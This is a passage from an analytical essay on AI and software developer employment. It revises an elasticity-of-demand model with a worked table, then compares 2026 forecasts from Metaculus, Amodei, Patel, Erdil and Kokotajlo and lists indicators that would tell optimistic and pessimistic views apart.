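The formula A^(ε − 1) can't settle this disagreement because it fails when AI does all the work, which is the case that matters most. If AI does half the work at no cost and people do the rest, output per person doubles. If AI does 90%, output per person rises tenfold, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 1.5, the formula multiplies the number of jobs by 1.4, 3.2 and 10 in these three cases. At 100% it gives an infinite number of jobs, although no jobs would remain.

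Bessen acknowledged this limit, writing that if machines replace people completely, demand for the product no longer affects employment because no people are needed to make it. He restricted his analysis to the next ten or twenty years partly for that reason, noting in 2019 that AI failed badly at many tasks people do.

A small change makes the model behave better. Suppose each program takes h hours of human work at a wage of w an hour, plus other costs c, such as computing power, that remain however little people do. The number of jobs is then proportional to

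h × (wh + c)^(−ε)

The table assumes a wage of $100 an hour, other costs of $100 per program and an elasticity of 1.5. Jobs start at 100.

| Human hours per program | Price | Jobs, with other costs | Jobs, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | $600 | 124 | 141 |
| 2 | $300 | 140 | 224 |
| 1 | $200 | 129 | 316 |
| 0.5 | $150 | 99 | 447 |
| 0.1 | $110 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0 | $100 | 0 | Infinite |

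Jobs peak when human work is down to two hours. Cutting human hours by 1% removes 1% of the jobs for a given amount of software. It also lowers the price by S percent, where S is labour's share of the cost as a fraction, so customers buy about ε × S percent more, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Jobs therefore grow only while ε × S is greater than 1. With an elasticity of 1.5, labour must make up more than two thirds of the cost.

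So employment can fall well before AI does everything, even if demand stays elastic. It can also hold steady for a long time first, so steady employment isn't evidence that the jobs are safe. In the example, employers need as many people after AI has removed 95% of the human work per program as they did at the start, but two thirds of those jobs disappear when the remaining half hour shrinks to six minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that better AI can't push human hours per program below some minimum. If they are right, jobs level off or grow with demand; otherwise, the jobs eventually disappear.

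### Forecasts made in 2026

In its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, Metaculus combines forecasts from the public and five professional forecasters, giving more weight to recent ones. It scores them against the BLS employer survey. The table shows the change in the number of US software developers since 2025, as forecast on 5 June and 5 December.

| Year | Median, June 2026 | Median, December 2026 | Middle half of the forecast, December |
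|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −1.0% | −1.4% | −6.5% to +2.5% |
| 2030 | −7.9% | −6.7% | −21.9% to +5.3% |
| 2035 | −8.1% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |

The medians changed little in six months, but the range for 2035 narrowed sharply. In June its upper end was 25% growth. Forecasters have largely given up on a boom in developer jobs without becoming much more worried about a collapse. BLS still projects 10% growth over the same ten years, though it warns that its method fails if technological change speeds up a lot.

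The forecasters also expect developers' median hourly pay to rise 3.9% by 2030 and 9.7% by 2035, compared with 1.5% and 3% for all employees. If employers keep hiring fewer beginners, one would expect fewer jobs at higher pay. Among the professionals on Metaculus, Nathan Metzger puts software development "#1 on the chopping block" because it has almost no legal protection, while Adonis da Silva thinks AI could be excellent at the work within two years without taking over all the roles.

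Amodei's newest forecast is much bolder. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he said AI models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. Small (2026) reported this in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, a headline that turned a claim about ability into one about jobs. AI does most of the coding at the leading companies, but in August, seven months after the forecast, it led about a quarter of research and development at Anthropic, by the company's own count. The forecast is behind schedule if it covers the whole job.

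The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it would take most of a decade. AI's rapid success in mathematics changed his mind, because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best. Researchers can test whether a new method makes models better, so AI can try many ideas and keep those that work.

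Patel (2026) agrees with the sceptics about today's systems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says it is "totally wrong" to look at a model like GPT-6 and expect it to automate all white-collar work, and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. His forecast depends on AI first automating AI research, which would produce systems without the current weaknesses. He could therefore be right even if the sceptics are right about why the jobs survived until 2026.

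Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that step. He thinks there is too little evidence that better AI could keep speeding up research without more computing power and real-world data. In a debate published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he put the chance of a runaway acceleration within three years at 10% to 20%, while his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is still within the career of someone who starts programming now.

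Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI that the leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other for coding. A company could reach this milestone, which is easy to mistake for job loss, and still employ every engineer, because in practice it can have both.

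### What would tell the two views apart

Total employment is a poor test, since both views allow it to stay level for years. Other measures should separate them sooner.

| Measure | If the limits last | If the forecasts were early |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per developer | Rise slowly while lines of code soar | Catch up with code as models improve |
| Human time per released change | Levels off | Keeps falling |
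| Jobs for experienced developers | Hold steady or grow | Fall, as they did for the youngest |
| Human approval of important code | Remains standard | Becomes rare without more failures |

Releases are the easiest to track, because Demirer and colleagues could repeat their study on agents from 2026 and 2027. If users of much better models still publish only 20% to 30% more releases, the models are probably not the bottleneck. Payroll records by age will quickly show whether losses spread to experienced developers. Human approval is the hardest to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps.

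Bessen's series can help with the separate question of whether demand keeps up. If output per developer starts growing faster but total software output does not, customers are not responding to lower prices, and jobs will suffer even if people remain essential. The employer survey will be the last to show any of this. Its first count based only on answers from autumn 2025 onwards, when agents were in wide use, will be for May 2028, and BLS is due to publish it in 2029.
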